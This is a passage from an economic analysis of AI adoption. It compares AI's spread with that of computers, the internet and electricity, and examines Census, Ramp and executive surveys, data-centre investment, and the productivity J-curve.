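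| Computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% of US workers used one at work after 7 years |
| Internet | Not given | Commercial opening, 1995 | Not given | 42% of US workers used it at work after 6 years |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% of employed US adults used generative AI in their jobs after 7 years |

The AI figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and comes from a quarterly survey of workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Two years earlier it was 33%. Computers took 16 years to reach a similar level, while the internet reached it about as quickly as AI.

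AI has spread faster among workers than computers did, and the gap is about the same whichever of the three stages we count from. This is because both technologies took about six years to get from the breakthrough to the first usable product, and about four more to reach a mass standard. In 1984, 25% of workers were using computers, 13 years after the microprocessor, seven after the first mass-market PCs and three after the IBM PC. For AI, the share was 45% about 13 years after AlexNet, seven after GPT-2 and three and a half after ChatGPT.

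The event that Esposito and Zhang pick for each stage matters more. GPT-2 is an odd choice for the first usable product. OpenAI published it as research and held back the full version for nine months for fear of misuse, and few workers could have done much with it. If ChatGPT was the first usable product, AI took three and a half years to reach 45%, a little over half the time the internet took to reach 42%. The finding that AI has spread no faster than the internet therefore depends on counting from GPT-2, which hardly anyone used at work.

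The start dates chosen for the older technologies are late, which makes those technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. Offices had used large central computers since the 1950s, and the 1984 survey counted people who worked at terminals connected to them. Factories had motors 13 years before the Niagara line. Counting from the first factory motor, electricity took about 21 years, not eight, to supply a tenth of factory power.

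These corrections would widen AI's lead, but two other differences narrow it. One is that the electricity figure is a share of all the power factories used, while the others count anyone who used the technology at all. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Someone with a terminal on their desk in 1984 probably used it most days, so daily use of AI may still have been behind daily use of computers at the same age.

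The other difference is the cost of trying the technology. In 1984 a firm had to buy a computer before anyone could use it, whereas a worker today can open a free chatbot on a machine the firm already owns. Household figures fit this explanation. Esposito and Zhang report that 39% to 45% of adults used generative AI at home five to six years after GPT-2. Home internet access, which also ran on equipment people already had, reached that level in its fifth year. PC ownership and electric service, which required new equipment or wiring, took 22 and 26 years.

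### The Census series

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the official measure of how many American businesses use AI. It goes to 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks, so each one receives it every twelve weeks. According to Allen, about 20,000 replied in each round at the end of 2025, a response rate of roughly 10%.

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. The question was poorly worded. According to the Bureau's account of its test interviews, quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business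 as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no, then mentioned that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the measured share rose to about 17%. The rise came from the change in measurement, not a rush to adopt AI. There is also a gap between the two series. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* notes that a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November.

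The break was also uneven across industries. Allen finds that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A manufacturer that used AI in its marketing or accounts would have said no to the old question because it did not use AI on the factory floor. Because the old series understated adoption much more in some industries than in others, rankings of industries from before November 2025 are unreliable.

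The series has risen steadily since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 17.3% of employers using AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, an increase of about 0.7 percentage points a month.

Businesses had predicted this quite well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026, when 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to use it within six months. The actual share was 21.8% in late July. Allen notes that firms' plans at the start of 2025 had also been about right. Planned use is therefore a helpful indicator, at least over six months, though it is unlikely to reflect a sudden change in what AI can do.

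The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time for political reasons. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, an executive order led it to replace the term "artificial intelligence". From 19 October, the survey asked whether a business had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The Bureau also rewrote the examples, which had been technical terms such as machine learning and voice recognition and now include customer service, pricing and marketing.

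These changes could push the answers in opposite directions. A business that uses a chatbot to draft emails may hesitate to say it uses super intelligence, but the more familiar examples may remind it of other uses. The first results under the new wording were 24.2% for the two weeks to 18 October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, compared with 24.6% before the change. Earlier results had moved by as much as 1.4 points from one survey to the next, so the series shows no visible break so far.

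Two results are too few to settle the question, and these businesses had seen the older wording twelve weeks earlier. The Bureau's next annual sample will be a better test, because those firms will see only the new term. In health care, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had jumped 2.8 points in the previous survey, so most of the fall was probably noise rather than an effect of the new wording.

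### Spending records and executives

Other measures give much higher figures. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses met this definition in September 2026, based on data covering more than 85,000 businesses.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which announces the series, says that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI. That figure covers only Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample of American firms. The article also notes that the data miss free tools, AI features inside other software and how heavily firms use what they buy. Leaving out free tools and built-in features would make Ramp's figure too low, yet it is more than twice the Census figure, so Ramp's customers are probably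 much keener on AI than the average business. Ramp was right that the old Census question missed many users, but it was also arguing for its own data, and the new question closed only a small part of the gap between the two figures.

The highest of the main figures, 69% of firms using AI, comes from a survey of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026, through panels run by central banks in the United States, Britain and Germany and by a university in Australia. The share was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Executives chose from a list that included text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Text generation was the most common use, at 41% of firms.

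It is possible to trace most of the way from the Census figure to the American executives' figure, because both are available for the end of 2025:

| Measure, late 2025 | US adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Census, old question | 10% |
| Census, new question | 18% |
| Census, new question, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Executives, large language models only, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Executives, any AI on the list, weighted by employment | 78% |

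Weighting by employment matters because large firms employ most workers and use AI more. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. Willison's chart of the Census data shows that AI use averaged 40.7% among firms of that size in the six surveys to early October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50 employees. The 78% is best read as the share of workers whose employer uses AI in some way, and Allen suggests treating it as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

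The table suggests that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are not the main reason the surveys disagree, although Allen thinks they are. Weighting the Census figure by employment adds 14 points, but 46 points still separate it from the executives' figure.

Some of that remaining gap probably comes from showing people a list. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the Census question with a European survey that names eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. In early 2025, 7% of US firms reported using AI in production, so the same ratio would imply that about 34% used it for any purpose. The Census Bureau's new question produced a rate of only 17%. The Bureau's longer questionnaires, which list more technologies and functions,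 also produce higher rates. A list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget, but it also brings in firms whose only AI is a minor feature of something else.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. A chief executive may know about projects that the person filling in a government form does not, but may also feel pressure to claim that the company uses AI. Nobody has measured either effect.

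Britain has a similar gap. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption in the government survey rose from 16% to 32% in a year. The executive survey had already found 71% adoption the previous winter.

The levels are not comparable, but each series can still show change over time. From December 2025 to September 2026, Ramp's figure rose by 9.3 points, or a fifth, and the Census figure by 6 points, or a third. Britain's executive panel, the only one of the four that had asked these questions before, went from 61% in early 2025 to 71% about nine months later. A forecaster can set a threshold on any one of these series, but a threshold such as "50% of businesses" needs to name the survey, because AI has already passed that level in Ramp's data and is only halfway there in the Census data.

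### From breadth to depth

All of these figures count a firm that has reorganized around AI the same as one where a manager sometimes asks a chatbot to edit a letter. Although 72% of the executives used AI themselves in a typical working week, their average use was 1.5 hours, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Only 7% used it for more than five hours. In Britain the average had risen by about half in less than a year, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours.

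Britain's container statistics measured use against the cargo that suited containers. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be the share of suitable tasks that people do with it. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by large language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. If hours are a fair guide to tasks, executives' use of AI is well below the 10% threshold. However, AI may shorten the tasks it affects, so hours probably understate its reach.

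Spending is even more uneven. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses by AI spending spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, and the top 10% about $650. The $7,400 figure is more than 600 times what the typical company spent, so the typical company spent at most about $12 per employee, less than the price of one ordinary chatbot subscription. An average across all firms would therefore mostly reflect spending by a small group of firms at the top.

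The most detailed evidence on depth comes from OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version of ChatGPT that organizations manage centrally for their staff. The total text it produced, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organizations that had signed up by June 2025.

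These two figures imply that about half of the growth came from existing customers. If total output was 1 in June 2025, it was about 7 in March 2026. Existing customers' output rose from 1 to about 4, which accounts for 3 of the 6 units of growth, and newer customers added the rest. Depth grew much faster than breadth. Existing customers roughly quadrupled their output in nine months, while the share of Ramp's customers that paid for any AI rose by a fifth over a later nine-month period.

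Growth accelerated in early 2026 for all groups of customers at the same time, whether they had joined recently or two years earlier. A better model or a change to the product is a more likely cause than staff gradually learning to use the tool, which would have affected the groups at different times. But a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens even if people don't use it more, and Chatterji and colleagues' token counts don't distinguish longer answers from greater use. Little of the growth came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

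OpenAI was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in showing rapid growth. Three of the five researchers were employees and the other two were paid contractors. The paper gives growth as multiples of the June 2025 level, so outsiders cannot tell how large the totals are. Its analysis of jobs and tasks excludes organizations that were no longer active six months after signing up. The paper also leaves out the growth of OpenAI's rivals, and some of OpenAI's growth may have come at their expense. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off after 2025, and Anthropic overtook it in 2026.

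No survey shows who uses AI within a firm in as much detail as the data from Chatterji and colleagues. They matched job titles to 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each had adopted OpenAI's product. In the average firm, 11% of weekly users were engineers and other technical staff, and 9% were executives, founders or partners. Finance and marketing each supplied about 5%, and sales about 4%. Many of the remaining users had no usable job title. OpenAI does not know how many engineers or accountants each customer employs, so these shares don't show how common AI use is within each occupation. Engineers may lead the list only because these firms employ many of them.

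The product's heaviest users were early-career workers and trainees, who sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. Managers and executives sent fewer than average, so the executive survey's figure of 1.5 hours a week may be a poor guide to how much the rest of the staff use AI.

The tasks were varied but mostly familiar. In any week, more than half of users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical computer work. Many also drafted messages, looked up facts, or worked on research, planning, legal questions or sales. Banks and insurers did more financial work, but the same few tasks accounted for most messages in every industry. Chatterji and colleagues see this breadth as consistent with a general purpose technology, and it does meet the criterion of wide use. However, nearly every office wrote documents and emails before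 AI, so the same pattern would appear if AI were only making existing steps cheaper. Message counts can't show whether the way work is organized has changed.

Other usage data suggest that people still start most of the work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that if software agents were working around the clock without human direction, businesses would use more AI at weekends, and the weekend share would be growing. In Ramp's records, token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at the weekend, as ordinary company card spending does, and the weekend share is not growing. The test would miss agents that work alone for hours after an employee starts them on a weekday morning, and agents that answer customers only during business hours. It does rule out a large and growing amount of AI work that runs independently of the working week, at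 least among Ramp's customers.

Spending growth has also been modest lately. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October 2026 than in September, a pace of about 22% a year. Use may not have slowed as much, because spending can lag behind use when prices fall.

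## Measuring investment and productivity

Adoption surveys are a weak measure of firms' commitment to AI, because a firm can use AI without investing much in it. Spending is a better measure, but public debate often conflates two kinds. Technology companies build AI by spending on chips, data centres, power supply and the training of new models. The firms that use AI make complementary investments, such as training staff and connecting AI to their existing software.

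Spending by builders is easy to see, but it is weak evidence that a technology is a platform, because builders invest according to what they expect other people to do with their product. Similar expectations led American utilities to order nuclear reactors that they later cancelled. Spending by users is stronger evidence, because a company such as an insurer that pays to reorganize its claims department around AI has usually tried the technology on its own work first, and it loses the money if the change fails. But most of this spending is hard to track because it is recorded as ordinary wages.

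### What it costs to build AI

Four companies do most of the visible spending. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reports that Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

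These totals measure investment in AI imprecisely because they include Amazon's warehouses and leave out much of what the companies rent. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes Hyperion, a data centre project that will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, and Meta will rent the site on a series of four-year leases from 2029. The rating agency Moody's put the large cloud companies' lease commitments at about $970 billion, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

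National accounts avoid this problem because they record a building whoever owns it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and on computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Part of this is unrelated to AI, since businesses bought computers before the AI boom too. Furman projects the 2015–2022 trend forward and counts only the spending above it, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for computers and adds data centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. Counting only spending above the trend understates AI investment if companies are cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for it.

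Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026). The four companies' spending is growing more slowly, at about 1.8-fold a year. The two figures cover different buyers and periods, but the gap suggests that a dollar buys more computing power each year, which fits the criterion that a general purpose technology keeps improving.

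AI investment has had a small effect on American GDP so far. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction comes from abroad, and imports don't add to American output. Imports probably also explain why economists have made contradictory claims about 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all of the growth in American GDP in the fourth quarter, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year.

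### Railways, telecoms and investors' losses

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the buildout with earlier American investment booms. The projections for AI assume that developers will build most of what they have announced:

| Investment | Period | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% a year | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% a year | Van Nieuwerburgh |
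| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% a year | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Telecom and fibre networks | 1996–2003 | 0.8% a year | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Data centres and all computing and communications equipment | 2026 | 2.5% | Furman |
| The part of this above the earlier trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | Furman |
| AI buildout, projected in March 2026 | 2025–2032 | 2.8% a year | Van Nieuwerburgh |

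Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* updates the projection, raising the total from $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Projected AI investment is larger than railway investment was. Counting only spending above trend, AI investment in 2026 was a little larger than investment in electrification and about half the size of investment in the railways. The projections are the least certain figures in the table. The March version is based on plans for up to 200 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2032. At the time, the country had about 50 gigawatts in operation and another 36 under construction.

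The railways reorganized American business. Chicago meat packers, for example, began to slaughter cattle locally and send the beef east in refrigerated wagons instead of shipping live animals. But many of the people who paid for the track lost their money. The bank Jay Cooke & Company, which had financed the Northern Pacific Railway, failed in September 1873 and set off a financial panic. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026), Liaquat Ahamed, a historian who has written a book about that crash, compares AI spending with a railway boom that took 2% to 3% of GDP.

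Telecom companies repeated the pattern on a smaller scale in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but the cable stayed in the ground, and cheap capacity later helped make video streaming and cloud computing possible. Investors' losses are therefore poor evidence about whether a technology is a platform.

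AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 as investors worried about financing and the return on AI spending. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). Investors may be right that the companies building AI will earn too little, but AI could still change their customers' businesses.

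A crash could leave less behind this time, though. Track and cable networks stay useful for decades, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that $5.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus goes on computing hardware, which newer chips may make obsolete within a few years. The next owner would get the building and power connection cheaply.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines earlier investment booms in several countries and finds little sign that they led to lasting increases in growth. Its method may be too pessimistic, because it compares growth in the five years after a boom with growth during it. The spending itself raises growth while it lasts, so the following years tend to look weak even if the new equipment is useful. Five of the six earlier booms were also in oil, mining or property.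 The sixth, the American technology boom of the 1990s, was followed by the sharpest slowdown of the six.

### What users spend

Aldasoro and colleagues also compare who invested in the dot-com and AI booms. By mid-2025, total American investment in information technology, including software, had reached 5% of GDP, slightly above its dot-com peak in 2000. Firms that used information technology drove almost all of the earlier boom, but firms that produce it are driving the current one. This suggests that users had committed more to the internet by 2000 than they had to AI by 2025.

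Part of the difference, however, is a change in who owns the machines. A retailer in 1999 bought its own servers, and the national accounts recorded the purchase as the retailer's investment. Today the retailer would probably rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft. The accounts would then record the investment under the technology company and count the retailer's payments as running costs.

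Other kinds of investment show little sign that firms are rebuilding themselves around AI. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. After adjusting for costs, spending on construction fell over the past year by 22% for factories and by 13% each for offices and warehouses. When American manufacturers adopted unit drive in the 1920s, they invested heavily in new plants designed for it. Firms can change office procedures without altering the building, though, so falling construction spending is weaker evidence about AI than it would have been about unit drive.

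The buildout may also be holding back AI companies' customers. Furman argues that the extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages other investment. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, which is in turn raising the prices of consumer electronics.

National accounts treat software and research as investment, but not most spending on training or reorganization. If a company has twenty employees spend a year redesigning its customer service, it records their salaries as ordinary expenses. The new system should last for years, but the statistics include only the labor used to build it, so the company appears less productive.

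*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate this hidden spending from company accounts. Building on earlier work, it treats 30% of a firm's selling, general and administrative costs as investment in its organization, and assigns a tenth of that to software and the rest to organizational capital. The method is reasonable for comparing firms over many years, but it can't detect a shift towards AI because the 30% is fixed. A company that moved its whole training budget from safety courses to AI would look the same as before.

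The direct evidence on AI is patchy. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) cites a McKinsey finding that employers' demand for people who can use and manage AI tools grew sevenfold in two years. It also cites a study by Workday, a maker of personnel software, which found that reviewing and correcting AI's output took up 37% to 40% of the time that AI saved. That time counts as investment, rather than overhead, only if the firm learns something from it, such as which tasks no longer need a check.

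冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, quotes Furman on how this spending differs between firms. Furman says some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet, so their measured productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. This breakdown is Furman's judgement, not a survey result. The first group is the relevant one for complementary investment.

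No official American series records how much firms spend on training people to use AI, preparing data for it, connecting it to other software or changing procedures. Ramp can track spending on AI subscriptions, but that excludes the staff time that goes into using the tools well. A useful survey would ask firms how many hours their employees spent on each of these activities and whether they expected the benefits to last longer than a year.

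### How the productivity J-curve works

Hidden investment distorts productivity statistics in a predictable way. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) works out the theory for general purpose technologies. An imaginary company with 100 employees, each producing $100,000 worth of goods a year, can illustrate it.

The company adopts a new technology and, for the first two years, takes ten people off production to write procedures, clean up data and train their colleagues. In the third year, all ten return to production, and the new methods raise output per person by 15%.

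| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People producing goods | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods sold | $10.0m | $9.0m | $9.0m | $11.5m |
| Unrecorded assets built | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m | $0 |
| Output including those assets | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m | $11.5m |
| Measured output per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |

Actual output did not fall in the first two years, because the ten employees were producing an asset instead of goods. Measured productivity nevertheless fell by 10% and then rose by 28%.

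The third-year jump is also overstated. The company now has $2 million worth of procedures and trained staff, and using them has a cost, just as using a machine does. If the asset wears out over five years and the company could have earned 10% on the money elsewhere, that cost is $400,000 in depreciation plus $200,000 in forgone returns, or $600,000 a year. Subtracting it from the $1.5 million of extra output leaves a gain of $900,000, or 9% of the original output. The statistics therefore understate the company's productivity at first and overstate it later. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

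For a whole economy, the correction applies to total factor productivity. Bounfour and colleagues give a formula for the error, which can be rearranged as:

true growth = (1 − *θ*) × measured growth + *θ* × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Here *θ* is hidden investment as a share of output, with that investment counted in output. The first part is the growth statisticians already record. The second adds the growth in the output of hidden assets and subtracts the growth in the capital firms use, assuming hidden assets grow at the same rate as recorded ones.

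Suppose hidden investment is 5% of output, measured productivity grows by 1% a year and capital grows by 3% a year. If hidden investment is growing by 20% a year, true productivity growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (20% − 3%) = 1.8%, so the measured figure is 0.8 percentage points too low. If hidden investment later shrinks by 10% a year, true productivity growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (−10% − 3%) = 0.3%, so the measured figure is 0.7 percentage points too high.

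If hidden investment grows by 4% a year, the error is zero. Hidden investment therefore distorts the growth rate only when its pace changes, whatever its size. An economy could spend heavily on training and reorganization every year, and the official growth rate would still be right as long as that spending grew as fast as everything else.

### How large the distortion has been

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data and estimated that, after adjusting for hidden assets associated with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than officially measured. The estimate covers what statisticians missed during the computer age, and its data end five years before ChatGPT's release.

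The estimate depends on stock prices because nobody records the hidden assets directly. Bounfour and colleagues, who use a similar approach, compare companies' market value with the assets on their books. If an extra dollar of software goes with two dollars of extra market value, they infer that the company also has another dollar of unrecorded assets, such as training and new procedures. This works only if investors value companies correctly. Chip makers' market value fell by a quarter in two months in the autumn of 2026, which under this method would imply a loss of hidden assets, though the companies' procedures had not changed. The estimate would also be too high if software-intensive companies were worth more because they faced little competition.

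Bounfour and colleagues tested the pattern on listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States between 2006 and 2020. In the United States, hidden assets associated with software caused official figures to understate total factor productivity growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. Including research and organizational capital raised the largest error to 1.6 points, in 2019. The error associated with software stayed below 0.4 points in Germany and Britain for most of the period, and the French and Japanese results were nearly flat.

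Bounfour and colleagues conclude that companies in continental Europe and Japan avoided costly changes to their organizations and relied on software that American companies had developed. The same technology was available in all five countries, much as electric motors were available to both American and British factories, so the difference seems to come from how companies used it.

The test has some weaknesses. The researchers estimated each company's software from its industry's average. Where a country's data implied that software was worth less than it cost, they used the average for all five countries. They report that setting the hidden assets to zero in such cases didn't change their conclusions.

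A more serious problem is that the American curve never turned up. Official figures understated growth for almost the whole period, and correcting for organizational capital alone did not produce a J. That correction produced a J only in Britain, where the error reached 0.8 points and reversed after 2018. Bounfour and colleagues explain the American result by saying that new hidden investment still outweighed the benefits of earlier hidden investment. They may well be right, but then their data end before the American transformation paid off.

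### The dispute over recent American data

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the payoff had begun. He estimated that American labour productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, about twice as fast as in earlier years, and said the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

That estimate came before the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its annual revisions in March. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, and the government revises both for months afterwards. Lowering 2025 output growth by half a point would lower productivity growth by about the same amount. The Bureau's averages over whole business cycles are steadier. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year in the cycle that began at the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous one, according to the March release as quoted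 by Bounfour and colleagues.

An improvement of 0.6 points a year is substantial, but most of it probably has causes other than AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The economists think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, so general skepticism about AI doesn't explain their conclusion.

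Furman reached a similar view, estimating in July 2026 that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.1% a year instead of 1.5% from the end of 2019 to mid-2026 would have made productivity about 4.3 percentage points higher, so AI would explain a little over a tenth of the improvement. In November Furman wrote that signs of a boost from AI were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large".

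A rough calculation from the adoption surveys supports Furman. In late 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. If they used it for 1.5 hours a week, as executives did, and in that time did work that would otherwise have taken 2.25 hours, they saved 0.75 of 40 hours, or 1.9%. That is about 0.8% across all workers, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT. The assumed speed-up is a guess, and some workers use AI far more than executives do, but use would have to be much heavier to explain a doubling of productivity growth in one year.

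Hazan cites growth accounting by Bontadini and colleagues that is more favourable to Brynjolfsson. It attributes half of the 2% average growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the most recent acceleration, to software and AI. This is good evidence that digital technology matters, but it is weak evidence about generative AI because the estimate combines AI with all other software and the period starts more than five years before ChatGPT.

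Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical than Furman. In the same article by 冯, he says that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. Total factor productivity excludes gains in output per hour that come from workers having more equipment. He adds that labour productivity growth slowed in 2026 and that total factor productivity, recalculated with the new data, was falling.

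### Can the J-curve excuse any result?

The J-curve can explain both Brynjolfsson's figures and Mihov's. Strong growth in 2025 would be the return on earlier investment, and falling productivity in 2026 would be the result of further investment. It can also explain why most executives report that AI has not affected their firms' productivity so far. A theory that fits every result would be useless for forecasting. The history of electricity doesn't make the theory easier to test, because the productivity surge of the 1920s came four decades after the first factory motor. A forecast that allowed AI the same delay could not be proved wrong before the 2060s.

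The theory attributes weak measured growth specifically to a rapid rise in hidden investment, and the formula gives an idea of how large that rise must be. Hidden investment has to rise by roughly 1% of GDP in a year to hide one percentage point of that year's growth. On Furman's figures, that is about $340 billion, or some $2,100 for each of about 160 million American workers.

The typical company in Ramp's records spends far less than this on the tools themselves, at most about $144 per employee a year at its July 2026 rate. Its hidden investment would have to grow by nearly fifteen times that amount in one year. Large companies spend much more, so the total is not impossible, but an increase on that scale would be visible in training budgets, consultants' revenues and the number of people working on internal projects. If surveys of these found little growth while productivity stayed weak,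 the J-curve could not explain the weakness.

The formula also makes Brynjolfsson's reading of 2025 harder to support. Official figures overstate growth when hidden investment slows, but most firms have barely begun to adapt to AI, and those that have begun are probably spending more each year. The harvest in 2025 would then have to come mainly from earlier investment in software and older kinds of machine learning. That is possible, but the figures would then be weak evidence about generative AI.

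Comparing firms would test the theory more strictly than national averages would. If the theory is right, firms that spend heavily on adapting to AI should first fall behind similar firms that do not, then overtake them within a few years of finishing the work. The theory would be in doubt if they stayed behind, or if productivity rose just as fast in industries that hardly used AI. Researchers would have to choose the comparison group and the waiting period before seeing the results, so that they could not extend the wait for firms that disappointed.

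The time employees spend checking AI's work could provide an answer sooner. If the checking is part of learning to use the technology, it should take up a smaller share of the time saved as firms gain experience and decide which output they can trust. If it still takes up 37% to 40% of the time saved in several years, among firms that have used AI throughout, it is a running cost and not an investment in an unmeasured asset that will raise productivity later.

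## Judging whether work has been reorganized around AI

In an adoption survey, a cotton mill that put a motor in its basement and kept its old shafts looks the same as a factory designed for motors. AI surveys have the same weakness. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should look beyond single tasks and study whole workflows, meaning all the steps between a request and a finished result.

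The history of the factory suggests a test with three levels. A firm can add AI to a procedure and otherwise leave it alone. It can redraw the procedure around what AI does well. Or its founders or managers can design the whole organization on the assumption that AI will do much of the work. An observer could look for these differences:

| What to observe | AI added to an unchanged procedure | Procedure redrawn around AI | Organization designed around AI |
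|---|---|---|---|
| Order of tasks | Same steps, some of them faster | Steps merged, dropped or done at the same time | Products and schedules assume that AI does the routine steps |
| Review | Colleagues check each other as before | People check AI's work, and AI checks some of theirs | People check samples and unusual cases |
| Tasks handed to agents from start to finish | Few or none | Some, within one procedure | Most routine tasks |
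| Team size | Unchanged | Smaller teams in that procedure | Small for the firm's output from the start |
| Layers of management | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Fewer, with managers who direct agents as well as people |
| Hiring mix | AI skills added to existing jobs | Fewer people for the steps AI does, more for review | Broad jobs that cut across old departments |

Outsiders can see hiring and sometimes team size, but both also change for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in sales. The order of tasks and how work is reviewed are more direct evidence, but usually only insiders can see them.

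A practical check is to ask what would happen if the AI service failed for a day. Staff who use AI as an extra tool would carry on more slowly. A procedure redesigned around AI would stop until someone worked out how to do it by hand, and a company designed around AI might have to stop serving customers. Researchers could observe this directly during real outages. But the check measures dependence, which is not quite the same as redesign. A publisher that replaced its translators with software would also be stuck, even if no other step had changed.

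### One software feature at three levels

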